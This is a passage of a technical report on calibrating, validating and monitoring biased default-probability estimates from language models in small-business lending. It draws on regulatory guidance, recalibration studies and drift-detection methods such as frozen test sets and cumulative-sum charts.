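Suppose half of the lender's 2,000 firms have a true PD of 3% and the other half 5%, but the model gives them all 3%. Adding 0.298 to the log-odds raises every PD to 4%, so the portfolio average is right and the lender correctly expects 80 defaults. But the adjusted PDs are one percentage point too low for the second group and one point too high for the first, whose PDs were correct before the adjustment.

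Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because they also give the same corrected PD to any two firms with the same stated PD. The lender needs another fact that separates the groups, such as industry. The lender could then leave the first group's log-odds unchanged and add 0.532 to the second group's.

Small segments make such corrections unreliable. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles this by fitting Platt scaling to all cases and to each segment, then taking a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. The segment's own coefficients get a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of past cases. The study applied the method to forecasting questions and to probabilities that did not come from a language model. In lending, the formula would give small segments too much weight. A segment of 50 loans would get a weight of one half, although at a PD of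 4% it would be expected to have only two defaults and would have a 13% chance of having none. It would be more sensible to base the weight on the number of defaults.

### How well recalibration works on language models

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 6,000 biological hypotheses. The models saw the results of related experiments and stated the probability that each hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Both models scored worse (0.277 and 0.288), mainly because their probabilities were generally too low.

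The researchers then fitted Platt scaling on half of the cases in each of three domains and applied it to the other half. The Brier scores fell to 0.200 for Claude and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the AUC changed by less than 0.001. Fitting two numbers per domain made the forecasts useful, whereas before they had been worse than assigning every case the same probability.

That success was on new cases from the same domain. Igoe and colleagues warn that the method needs representative past outcomes and may fail if the population changes. To test a related kind of transfer, they trained a smaller Qwen model on two domains and tested it on the third. It kept 58–86% of the calibration improvement gained by training on all three domains, but almost none of the improvement in separating true from false hypotheses. The calibration result is less reassuring for a bank because half of the hypotheses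 were true in every domain. A lender that moves from a portfolio with 4% defaults to one with 10% also has to adjust to the new average default rate.

*Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates language models' uncertainty without access to their internals, reports a similar pattern. In domains absent from its training data, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 and isotonic regression to 0.080, but neither restored the lost ability to rank. In a separate test on new models, the researchers fitted the corrections on only 100 labelled examples. For a lender, 100 loans at a PD of 4% would contain about four defaults, and a constant shift estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.5, larger than the bias it was meant to remove.

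Some corrections cannot remove a signed bias, however much data the bank has. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number without adding a constant, so it cannot move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted four methods on 1,000 cases each. For DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings of emotional arousal in texts, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and three-parameter beta calibration reduced the calibration error from 0.534 to about 0.03. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.313, with a Brier score of 0.251, about the same as answering 50% every time.

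A correction borrowed from another task can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a slope of √3, about 1.73, from earlier work, on the theory that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The same slope would be seriously harmful on the lender's portfolio, because it would turn a stated 3% into 0.24%.

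Recalibration also does little for a model that is already well calibrated. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried Platt scaling with a separate offset for each source of questions. Preliminary results showed small gains for Kimi K2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no statistically clear overall gain. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested conventional models that predict whether customers will leave a telephone company. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the worst models but slightly worsened one that was already well calibrated. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models. A bank should therefore compare the corrected and uncorrected PDs on cases it did not use to fit the correction, and keep the uncorrected ones if they perform as well.

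### Correcting the bias through the prompt

Changing the prompt has worked much less well than collecting data on defaults, though it seems easier. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studied a model that overreacted to recent information in its forecasts. Telling it "You are a sophisticated rational investor" did not correct the bias. After the researchers trained the model further on the task, the overreaction was no longer statistically significant.

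Instructions that name the bias have had similar results. The unsuccessful prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* included warnings about overconfidence, anchoring and round numbers. Two other prompts, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, made forecasts significantly worse.

Giving the model the actual base rate is more promising. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%, which was the true rate, calibration improved modestly, but ranking got worse. A shift in log-odds corrects the average without worsening the ranking, and the bank can calculate its effect on each PD in advance.

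Further training can improve ranking as well as calibration. Igoe and colleagues had 96,000 training cases, and their best trained version of Qwen had a Brier score of 0.177, better than recalibrated Claude's. A lender with 80 defaults has far too little data for this, and the trained model would need its own validation as a new model.

### What supervisors expect of a correction

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) sets out the most detailed expectations. Principle 5 covers post-model adjustments, restrictions on use, and exceptions. A firm should be able to justify an adjustment, explain how staff calculate it, and state when they will reduce or remove it. Senior managers should support adjustments to important models, and independent reviewers should check the data, the reasoning and the result, and look for the root cause. A bank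 that rents a language model cannot inspect its parameters, but it can test whether the bias shrinks when the prompt includes a base rate or asks for decimal places.

Firms should also report results with and without the adjustment. The lender's report to its credit committee would show 60 expected defaults before the correction and 80 after it. If the report showed only the 80, the committee could not tell how much of the forecast came from the model.

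Adjusting one model can damage another that uses its output, so the principles call for assessing related models too. In the earlier scorecard example, the constant already offset the language model's bias by 0.149. If the bank adds 0.298 to the language model's log-odds and leaves the scorecard alone, it corrects the same error twice. A firm with a true PD of 4% then gets an estimate of 4.6%.

Under the principles, exceptions include models that a firm keeps using even though they persistently breach their performance limits or back-tests contradict them. The lender's uncorrected model could qualify. The firm should set a maximum tolerance for such deviations, with controls such as an alternative model or closer review, and remedies such as recalibration. Separately, exceptions for model use, such as using a model before anyone has validated it, should be temporary and subject to adjustments.

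These expectations are lighter than those in the 2022 consultation. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), some firms feared that strict rules would discourage useful adjustments, and the regulator changed the text to recognize proportionality. It also removed three detailed clauses on escalation after hearing that restrictions on use are not always appropriate. The regulator's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) amended only a paragraph on implementation and left Principle 5 unchanged.

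Canada's guideline gives the approver more discretion to accept known weaknesses if there are safeguards to compensate for them. The Canadian regulator, OSFI, lists examples of controls that include a narrower scope, capital reserves against potential losses and contingency plans. The bank must also record a model's limitations and approved uses in its inventory. OSFI sets no test for whether a safeguard is sufficient. For a bias in a known direction, an obvious test is whether the corrected probabilities of default match the default rates among borrowers whose outcomes the bank did not use to fit the correction.

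### When the model should be replaced

Under SS1/23, a bank should consider whether a large or recurring adjustment for the same weakness means that the model's design is flawed. The bank doesn't have to replace every model that needs a permanent correction, since recalibration is one of the remedies the regulator lists. A shift of 0.30 that stays the same for years takes almost no work to apply, and the bank can validate it as part of the model instead of treating it as a temporary overlay.

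An unstable correction is a stronger reason to replace the model. If, after allowing for changes in the economy, the required shift is +0.30 in one period and −0.20 in the next, the bank cannot know which shift the next borrowers need. The bank might refit the correction every month, but small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to manage this risk in models that recalibrate themselves.

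The number of separate corrections also matters. In the example with true PDs of 3% and 5%, two industry corrections were enough. A lender that needs different shifts for dozens of combinations of industry, region and firm size is estimating most of each PD from its own default records. It would do better to fit a scorecard directly to those records and perhaps keep the language model as one input.

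A fitted slope close to zero is another reason to limit use, because the model's PDs are then only weakly related to which firms default. With a slope of 0.2, two firms with stated PDs of 1% and 10% would have corrected odds of default that differed by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 11 before the correction. The corrected PDs could be exactly right on average and still give the lender little help in telling risky firms from safe ones.

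A well-corrected model may still be worse than a simpler one. In the credit card study by Datta and Prahallad, the language model ranked borrowers about as well as a random forest only when its prompt contained the random forest's own PD. The combination's recall (the share of defaulters it flagged) was 0.118 higher than the random forest's. But a bank can also raise the random forest's recall by lowering its cut-off and accepting more false alarms, so the higher recall is weak evidence that the bank needs the language model.

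### Limits on what the model may do

A bank that can't fully correct a bias can avoid using the PDs in decisions where the bias would do harm. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to consider restrictions when validators find a significant deficiency, or when tests show that a serious breach has occurred or is likely. Firms can allow use only under strict controls or prohibit specific uses. For US banks, Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework describes similar limits in a record of what an AI system may and may not do, and when a person must review or suspend it.

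The lender could let staff use the PDs to decide which files to read first but not to set interest rates. This works when the bias shifts every firm's log-odds by the same amount, because the order of the firms stays the same, but a bias that differs by industry can change the order. In the example with two groups, the model gave every firm a PD of 3% and so could not rank them. Validators should therefore test ranking separately, within industries and across them, before they approve this use.

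The model could summarize the file for a credit officer without stating a PD. This keeps a biased PD out of the pricing formula, but the memo's wording can still carry the bias. Calling a firm "low risk" may influence the officer as much as stating a PD of 3%, and the bank can't measure the bias in those words by comparing them with a default rate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit risk study, documents a reproducible failure in explanations written by a language model and recommends checking every explanation after the model generates it. The bank can keep the bias measurable by having the model also produce a PD that only validators see.

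A maximum loan size limits the damage from a large mistake about one firm. It does much less against a bias in one direction, which adds up across loans. With a loss given default of 45%, understating the probability of default by one percentage point costs 0.45% of the amount lent each year. On total lending of 20 million, the unexpected cost is 90,000 a year, whether the lender makes 400 loans of 50,000 or 40 loans of 500,000. The lender should therefore cap total lending that depends on the model as well as the size of each loan.

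The model should not be used where outcomes are missing, because a correction fitted to existing borrowers may be wrong for industries the lender has never served or for applicants its old policy would have refused. The lender could exclude these firms or send them through its ordinary credit process. It could also approve a small, capped number of them each year to collect outcomes.

The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, it recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations and choosing controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A lender could treat a language model the same way. But urgency is a poor reason to approve loans automatically using an unvalidated PD, because the loans will stay on the books long after validation has found the bias.

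### Can human reviewers correct the bias?

Banks often propose human review as the safeguard for an imperfect model. The OCC framework distinguishes between a person who approves each output before anyone uses it and one who monitors the system and can intervene. Approving each output does little against probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, because a reviewer can't detect that bias from a single file.

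Reviewers may also move their own estimates towards the model's. Suppose an officer's unaided PDs are right on average, but the officer gives the model's figure 60% of the weight when combining the two in log-odds. The final estimate then contains 60% of the model's bias. For a firm with a true PD of 4%, the officer settles on about 3.4%, even though the bank's records show that a person reviewed the estimate.

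In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute gave volunteers a simulated medical classification task and an AI assistant that made a systematic error. Volunteers who had its help tended to make the same error, and they kept making it after the researchers took the assistant away. Experts can also be swayed by a suggested number. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents inspected a house and valued it higher when the researchers gave them a higher listing price, although few of the agents said they relied on it.

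In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to predict loan defaults with the help of a risk model. The participants could not reliably judge the model's accuracy, and they did not adjust their reliance on it to its performance. They were not credit officers. Credit officers know more about borrowers, but they may also have reasons to welcome a low PD, as the 2011 US guidance recognized.

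Reviewers catch some errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But those errors varied from case to case, and staff had other information that could contradict a score. When every file's score is off by one point, an officer rarely sees anything that contradicts it.

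Having reviewers make their own estimates before they see the model's can help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. A lender could have officers record their own PDs for a random sample of, say, 100 files before they see the model's. The bank would then have an independent average to compare with the model's, as well as better reviews of those files.

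The bank should also correct the PD before it reaches the officer. If officers see 3% with a warning that the model understates risk, each has to guess how much to correct it, and some will ignore the warning. This is in tension with the British expectation that firms present results with and without adjustments. The bank could give both figures to the committee and the bank's validators, and show officers the uncorrected PD only after they have recorded a decision.

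### A sample approval condition

An approver could combine these measures for the example lender as follows. The figures are illustrative.

> The committee approves the named model version and prompt for estimating twelve-month PDs of small businesses, subject to the following conditions. The system must add 0.298 to the log-odds of every stated PD before a credit officer sees it, and must store both figures. Only the validators may change this correction. Officers may use the corrected PD to sort files and as supporting evidence for loans of up to 50,000, but nobody may use it for automatic approval, pricing, provisions or capital. New lending that relies on the PD may not exceed 20 million in total. Officers must assess a firm without the model if the lender has recorded fewer than 25 defaults in the firm's industry. For a random one in ten files, the officer must record a PD before seeing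 the model's. The model owner must report expected defaults to this committee with and without the correction, overall and by industry. Approval ends after twelve months, or immediately if the model version or prompt changes, unless the committee renews it.

The third condition limits losses if the correction is too small. If the true PD were 6% rather than the corrected 4%, expected losses on 20 million of lending would be 180,000 a year higher than planned. The fourth condition may exclude a large part of the portfolio at first, because 80 defaults a year across ten industries is only about eight per industry. A lender that finds this too strict could accept fewer defaults per industry, but it would then have less evidence on whether its restaurants and shops need the same 0.298 correction.

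## How should the bias be monitored after approval?

Testing a twelve-month PD against defaults takes a year, but a vendor can replace the language model overnight. By the time defaults show that a correction of 0.298 no longer fits, the lender may have made a year's worth of loans using it. The lender therefore needs a quick way to detect changes in the PDs, as well as the slower comparison with defaults that shows whether they are accurate.

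### What supervisors expect

The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms in October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank's slides from the event, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that firms monitor a model more or less often depending on its risk tier, but mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA suggested that checks every six months may be too infrequent for a dynamic model, such as one that recalibrates itself. A vendor's update can change a rented language model's PDs just as quickly, even though the model doesn't learn from the lender's defaults.

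The PRA suggested numerical triggers for revalidation, fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches that shut a model off. It also recommended tracking small changes that add up. It offered these as points for discussion, not new requirements. Its slides attribute deteriorating performance to poor testing during development, but that explanation fits rented models badly, because a lender can test one thoroughly and still receive a different model a month later.

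OSFI addresses vendors' changes more directly, listing "version updates" among the things a bank should track. It also expects banks to have thresholds for breaches, criteria for material changes, and contingency plans in case a model fails or becomes unavailable. A change to a model's algorithm or parameters should prompt a review.

US banks have more freedom. The Federal Reserve and OCC guidance, which excludes generative AI, lets the frequency of monitoring depend on the model, its materiality and the availability of new data. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework for examiners allows a bank to set thresholds based on a system's expected variability and rate of change. A bank that sets them this way has to measure both the variability and the rate of change.

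### How much outputs change

Some of the variation is random. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on the same questions and reports an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points per question with GPT-5.4. It calls the forecasts highly stable, which is reasonable for a probability near 50%, but an error of 4.1 points would be larger than a PD of 3%. Low probabilities probably vary by fewer points, though a bank would have to confirm this on its own files. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. Only about 4% of the variance came from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response, and the rest came from differences between responses.

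Setting the temperature to zero does not always make the answers identical. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, repeated finance tasks 16 times at that setting. Two small models produced the same text every time, but GPT-OSS-120B's outputs matched in only 12.5% of runs. The test compared whole texts, so two answers with the same PD but different explanations would count as different.

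Random variation largely cancels over 2,000 loans, and a bank can reduce it for a single firm by averaging several runs. Averaging doesn't remove a signed bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found when twelve language models graded student essays.

Sunkavalli also measured how grades changed between model versions. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, five version changes moved the average grade by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. The first two were successive updates of Claude Sonnet, so the grader became more lenient and then much harsher. A lender can't assume that the next version of its model will err in the same direction as the last.

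The bank also cannot assume that the next version will be better. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases, and the newest matched the human data worst, although the test used only 14 pairs of questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) shows that a version with a higher overall score can fail on cases the old one got right. A vendor's improved benchmark results are therefore little evidence about the PDs of restaurants.

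### Changes that keep the same name

Providers sometimes change a model service without giving it a new version name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x", recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply, and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models with published weights, so publishing the weights does not guarantee that a hosting company will serve them unchanged.

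The test costs about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. No provider confirmed the details of a suspected change. A shift in the reply to "x" also doesn't show whether PDs have moved, so a bank should use this test only to decide when to run a fuller one.

Even a dated version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same dated GPT-4o version in May and June 2026, and attributes them to an unannounced update. This is a single case with eight runs in each month, and a software fault in the experiment could also explain it, because all eight June runs gave exactly zero. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same version between June and December 2025.

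Version pinning, in which a customer requests a fixed version by name, still prevents many surprises. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that all of them offered versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the developer can point at newer versions. DeepSeek kept one alias through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The paper found no developer that let outsiders verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated.

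A pinned version also has an end date, which can depend on where the bank rents it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A bank could gain time by moving to a host that keeps the model longer, but it would have to test the model again because hosts may add their own content filters. The most useful contract term is a notice period long enough to run the old and new versions side by side. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers avoids forced retirement but gives up access to the strongest closed models.

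### A frozen set of cases

The bank can detect most changes that matter by running a fixed sample of loan files, called a frozen set, through the model every day with the live prompt and settings. Because the files stay the same, any change in the outputs beyond random variation comes from the model or the systems around it.

Suppose the lender scores the same 200 frozen files every day, and each file's log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The daily average then has a standard error of about 0.021. If the lender knows the normal average well and sets an alert at three standard errors, or 0.064 in either direction, chance alone will trigger it about once a year.

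Suppose the average PD on the frozen set falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. The log-odds have fallen by 0.147, more than twice the alert level, so the lender knows the same day that the model has changed. The old correction of 0.298 now raises the PD only to about 3.5%. If the true PD is still 4%, the lender will expect 69 defaults when it should expect 80.

The lender can't tell from the frozen set which version is closer to the truth; it needs later outcomes for that. Its original year of data was also compatible with a true PD of 3.5%. If 3.5% were right, the update would have cancelled an error in the correction. In the meantime, the lender could raise the correction to 0.445, which would return the average to the 4% it approved but keep any error in that figure.

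This repair works only if the update moved all the PDs by roughly the same amount in log-odds. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe three ways in which a new version can change the scores on a frozen set. They tested updates of three open models that graded research proposals:

| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate |
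| The order of cases | Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Keep the old version or rescore every case |
| The ability to tell cases apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new version |

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a credit officer who read only a model's explanations might not notice such a failure. The Gemma result shows why the lender should also report results on the frozen set by industry and risk level.

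Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to the model before a switch. They test whether the order has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, a sensible standard for a noisy model. They chose their thresholds after seeing some of the results, so a bank should set its own. One of their thresholds rejects any model that gives more than half of cases the same score, which would wrongly reject a good PD model if most borrowers were alike.

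A small frozen set can detect a large change, but measuring a small one takes more files. Sunkavalli's check on 20 essays would usually have caught four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays. If the effect of the lender's update varied between files with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, a standard test on 20 files would detect an average change of −0.147 across the portfolio only about a quarter of the time. With 200 files, the 95% interval for that change would run from about −0.22 to −0.08.

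The sample should also resemble the files the model receives. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on specially chosen cases and by 0.73 on a broader pool. The lender should therefore draw its frozen files at random from recent applications, including ones it refused.

Counting changed decisions is a weaker check. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a person. In the running example, if the lender approves every firm with a corrected PD below 5%, this share would be zero because the update from 4% to 3.5% changes no decision. *RADE* recommends combining the measure with others.

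Frozen files also become less useful over time, because a newer model version may have been trained on data about later events, which alone could change its PDs. The lender can add recent files each quarter while keeping some old ones for continuity. It should also run the set at different hours, because *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that the outputs of a fixed version may shift over time.

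### Live files and the challenger

The frozen set can't detect changes in the borrowers, so the bank also has to track the PDs and inputs of live applications. A common summary is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each PD band with the share when the model was approved. The index doesn't show whether PDs have risen or fallen, so the bank should also report the average log-odds.

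Running the scorecard on the same live files helps to explain a change. If the average live PD falls, the other two measures point to different causes:

| Frozen set | Scorecard on live files | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The language model or its settings changed |
| Steady | Falls | Applicants became safer, at least on paper |
| Steady | Steady | The text of the files changed |

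In the third case, applicants or brokers may have learned which phrases lower the model's PDs, or the bank may have redesigned its form. The scorecard ignores text, so neither change would affect its PDs.

### A chart for slow drift

A daily alert works well for sudden changes but can miss a gradual one. Suppose the lender compares the two models on 100 new applications a month. As in the earlier comparison of challengers, the average gap between them has a standard error of 0.08. A permanent drop of 0.08 would be hard to see in any one month, but the evidence accumulates. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds it up:

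Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far the language model's log-odds have fallen relative to the scorecard's since approval, measured in standard errors. Subtracting the allowance k, often 0.5, each month keeps random variation from building up. The sum starts at zero, cannot go below it, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. A second chart with the sign of x reversed detects PDs that drift upwards.

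In the example, the update widens the gap with the scorecard from −0.324 to −0.471. The drop of 0.147 is 1.84 standard errors, so the sum rises by an average of 1.34 a month. It reaches about 1.3 after one month, 2.7 after two and 4.0 after three, so it passes a limit of 3 in the third month.

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table gives approximate averages for k = 0.5, assuming that the monthly gaps are independent and normally distributed:

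| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay for a drop of 0.08 | Delay for a drop of 0.147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months | 4 months |

By comparison, a rule that applied to each month separately and required a drop of three standard errors would take nearly four years on average to detect the drop of 0.08. The lender will get more false alarms from the chart if it estimates the normal gap from only a few months or runs a separate chart for every industry. With ten industry charts and a limit of 3, it should expect about one false alarm a year.

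### Late payments and defaults

Missed payments are the first evidence from borrowers of whether the PDs are right. If 160 of the 2,000 firms normally fall 30 days behind within six months, and 80 default within twelve, the lender gets twice as many events in half the time. The lender has to check its own records to see how often late payers go on to default. A payment holiday can reduce late payments without making borrowers safer.

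For defaults themselves, the lender can use a version of the chart that allows each borrower to have a different PD:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + c × y − ln(1 − p + p × eᶜ))

For each loan that reaches the end of its twelve months, p is the corrected PD, y is 1 for default and 0 otherwise, and c is the error in log-odds that the lender wants to detect. With p at 3.47% and c at 0.147, a default adds 0.142 to the sum and a loan that doesn't default subtracts 0.0055. The sum tends to fall if the PDs are right and rise if the true PD is 4%.

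This is much slower than comparing models. If about 167 of the lender's PDs reach the end of their year each month, and the limit allows one false alarm in ten years, the chart takes nearly two years on average to detect the error. The lender also has to wait twelve months for the first outcomes, for a total of almost three years. Even this estimate assumes firms default independently. A recession would set off the same alarm even if the PDs were accurate, so validators should check whether the scorecard's forecasts were off by a similar amount before they attribute the error to the language model.

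### Applicants the bank refused

The lender observes defaults only among the firms it lent to, and the model helped choose those firms. Suppose every applicant has a true PD of 5%, but the model randomly gives half of them 4% and the other half 6%. Its signed bias over all applicants is zero. If the lender approves only firms with a stated PD below 5%, every approved firm has a stated PD of 4%, and the lender measures a bias of −1 percentage point. A correction fitted to those firms would raise the other half's stated PDs from 6% to about 7.5%, further from the true 5%.

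The opposite error, a PD that is too high, may never appear in the records. If an update gives sound restaurants a PD of 9%, the lender stops lending to them. Its remaining borrowers default at the predicted rate, so the outcome charts show no problem. The frozen set would show the jump in PD if it included restaurants, but it would not show whether the higher PD was wrong.

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the firms the model would refuse. Suppose the model would refuse 1,000 firms a year, and the lender picks 50 of them by lottery for loans of 10,000 each. If their PDs average 8% and the lender loses 45% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is 18,000 a year. The lender would need about 230 such loans, made over four to five years, to have an 80% chance of showing that a stated PD of 8% was really 4%. When the lender combines these loans with ordinary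 ones to estimate the bias over all applicants, each sampled loan must count as 20, because it represents 20 firms the model would refuse.

Credit bureau data on how refused firms performed with other lenders are cheaper and cover more firms. But firms that found another lender were probably safer than those that did not, and they may have borrowed less or on different terms, so these data tend to make the refused group look too safe. Some banks instead estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar PDs. That method can't reveal this kind of error, because it assumes that the same PD means the same default risk in both groups.

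### Triggers and who acts on them

The lender should write down its triggers, and who responds to each, before approval. Under OSFI's guideline, the model's owner coordinates monitoring and the validators, whom it calls reviewers, assess the results. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block any update that fails the lender's tests until someone reviews it. These gates work for pinned versions but can't block silent changes, because the lender learns of those only after they have taken effect.

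The limits below are illustrative:

| Signal | Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor announces a new version or retirement | Any notice | Owner | Stay on the old version; run both on the frozen set |
| Frozen set, average | More than 0.064 from the level at approval | Owner | Repeat the run; if confirmed, switch to the fallback the same day |
| Frozen set, order | Changes more than between two runs of the approved version | Validators | Block the new version |
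| Gap with the scorecard | Cumulative sum above 3 | Validators | Find the cause within a month |
| Late payments | Above the expected range for two quarters | Owner and validators | Compare by industry; tighten lending limits if needed |
| Matured defaults | Cumulative sum above its limit | Validators, then approver | Recalibrate, restrict or replace the model |
| Missing or impossible PDs | More than 1% of files in a day | Staff on duty | Use the kill switch |

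The owner should always compare results on the frozen set with those at approval, not with those of the previous version. Five updates that each lowered the log-odds by 0.05 would all stay within a limit of 0.064 if the owner compared each version only with the one before. Together they would lower the log-odds by 0.25, nearly as much as the original bias.

The lender's scorecard is a natural fallback, since it already runs on every application and doesn't depend on the language model's vendor. A second language model on the same hosting service could fail at the same time as the first. The approver should agree in advance which loans the scorecard may support. Staff should also practise the switch, because an untested fallback may not work when needed.

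Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it. An employee who sees PDs of zero on a Saturday should be able to shut it off without calling a committee. If the alarm is false, the bank will have lent on the scorecard for a few days. Only the approver should be able to restart the model, after validators have compared its PDs on the frozen set with those at approval and decided whether the 0.298 correction still applies.

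## Where do the frameworks fall short for general-purpose models?

The lender can test, correct and monitor its language model much like an ordinary PD model because it has fixed the version, the prompt and the task. Banks also use general-purpose models much more freely, and one model may summarize complaints, draft credit memos and answer questions about internal policy. Xiao (2026), in *The do-it-all machine*, reported in April that banks were racing to understand the risks of such systems. Existing principles can be extended to cover most of the problems this creates, but they work least well for errors shared across many uses or many banks.

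### What counts as the model

A scorecard is a formula with weights, and a bank that changes a weight knows it has a new version to review. A language model's PD estimate depends on the vendor's model, but the prompt, the retrieved documents, their order, and settings such as temperature also affect it. Bank staff can change the bias by editing any of these, so they are in effect parameters, although they look like ordinary text and office software.

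A developer can also overfit prompts. Suppose the developer tries 50 prompts on the lender's 2,000 past files and keeps the one with the highest AUC. If every prompt had a true AUC of 0.75, and the correlation between their measured AUCs was 0.9, the winner would still score about 0.77 by luck. The usual remedy still applies, which is for the validator to test the chosen prompt on borrowers the developer did not use. But splitting the 80 defaults in half leaves only 40 for each of them, so the developer should also record every rejected prompt to show how extensive the search was.

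According to *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), exhaustive validation is infeasible because people can phrase the same task in different ways. For example, an instruction with ten optional sentences has 1,024 versions. The paper still supports testing before launch, but recommends adding controls and validation that continue while the model runs.

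The usual answer is to validate each use as its own model. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work under the 2011 US guidance. They work at the large US bank Wells Fargo but write in a personal capacity. Their process first rates a use case's risk by how much the business relies on the output and how much harm an error would do. Validators then review the choice of underlying model, the prompts and the settings together as the model's specification. The bank restricts the system to the approved task before launch, and afterwards records all or some interactions to catch misuse.

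The current US guidance would support the same approach if it covered generative AI. The Federal Reserve recommends that banks start development with a clear statement of purpose. It also recommends that they document, justify and evaluate any adjustments that tailor a vendor's model to their needs. A prompt that turns a general-purpose model into a PD model is such an adjustment.

This approach suits the example lender, which sends every file through one prompt, but not a general assistant. One loan officer might type "How worried should I be about this bakery?" while a colleague words the question differently, so the bank has no single prompt whose bias it can measure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest giving staff a set of pre-designed prompts. The bank could also block credit questions in the assistant and send officers to the approved system, though officers could probably get around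 the block by rephrasing.

Validating every use takes a lot of staff time. If a bank had 300 uses and each took one validator four weeks, the total would be about 26 person-years. When the vendor retired the underlying model, the bank would have to redo much of that work for all 300 uses at once. A bank can save effort by reviewing low-risk uses lightly, but only if its risk ratings are sound. The Bank of England's slides from its 2025 roundtable describe firms whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity, but whose inventories listed some as low.

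A bank that validates each use separately also overlooks what the uses have in common. Three hundred inventory entries may each look minor even though they all depend on one vendor's model. A two-level inventory would help, with one entry for the underlying version that lists its supplier, training cutoff and known weaknesses, and a separate entry for each use that contains its prompt and test results. When the version changed, the bank could see which uses to retest. The OCC's framework for examiners allows this, since according to Morrison Foerster a bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to that system's provenance and ownership.

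### Judging soundness without a theory

A validator can check each weight in a scorecard against credit theory. More debt should raise the PD, so a negative weight on debt needs an explanation. A language model has no single weight on debt to check, and its written explanation may leave out what moved the PD.

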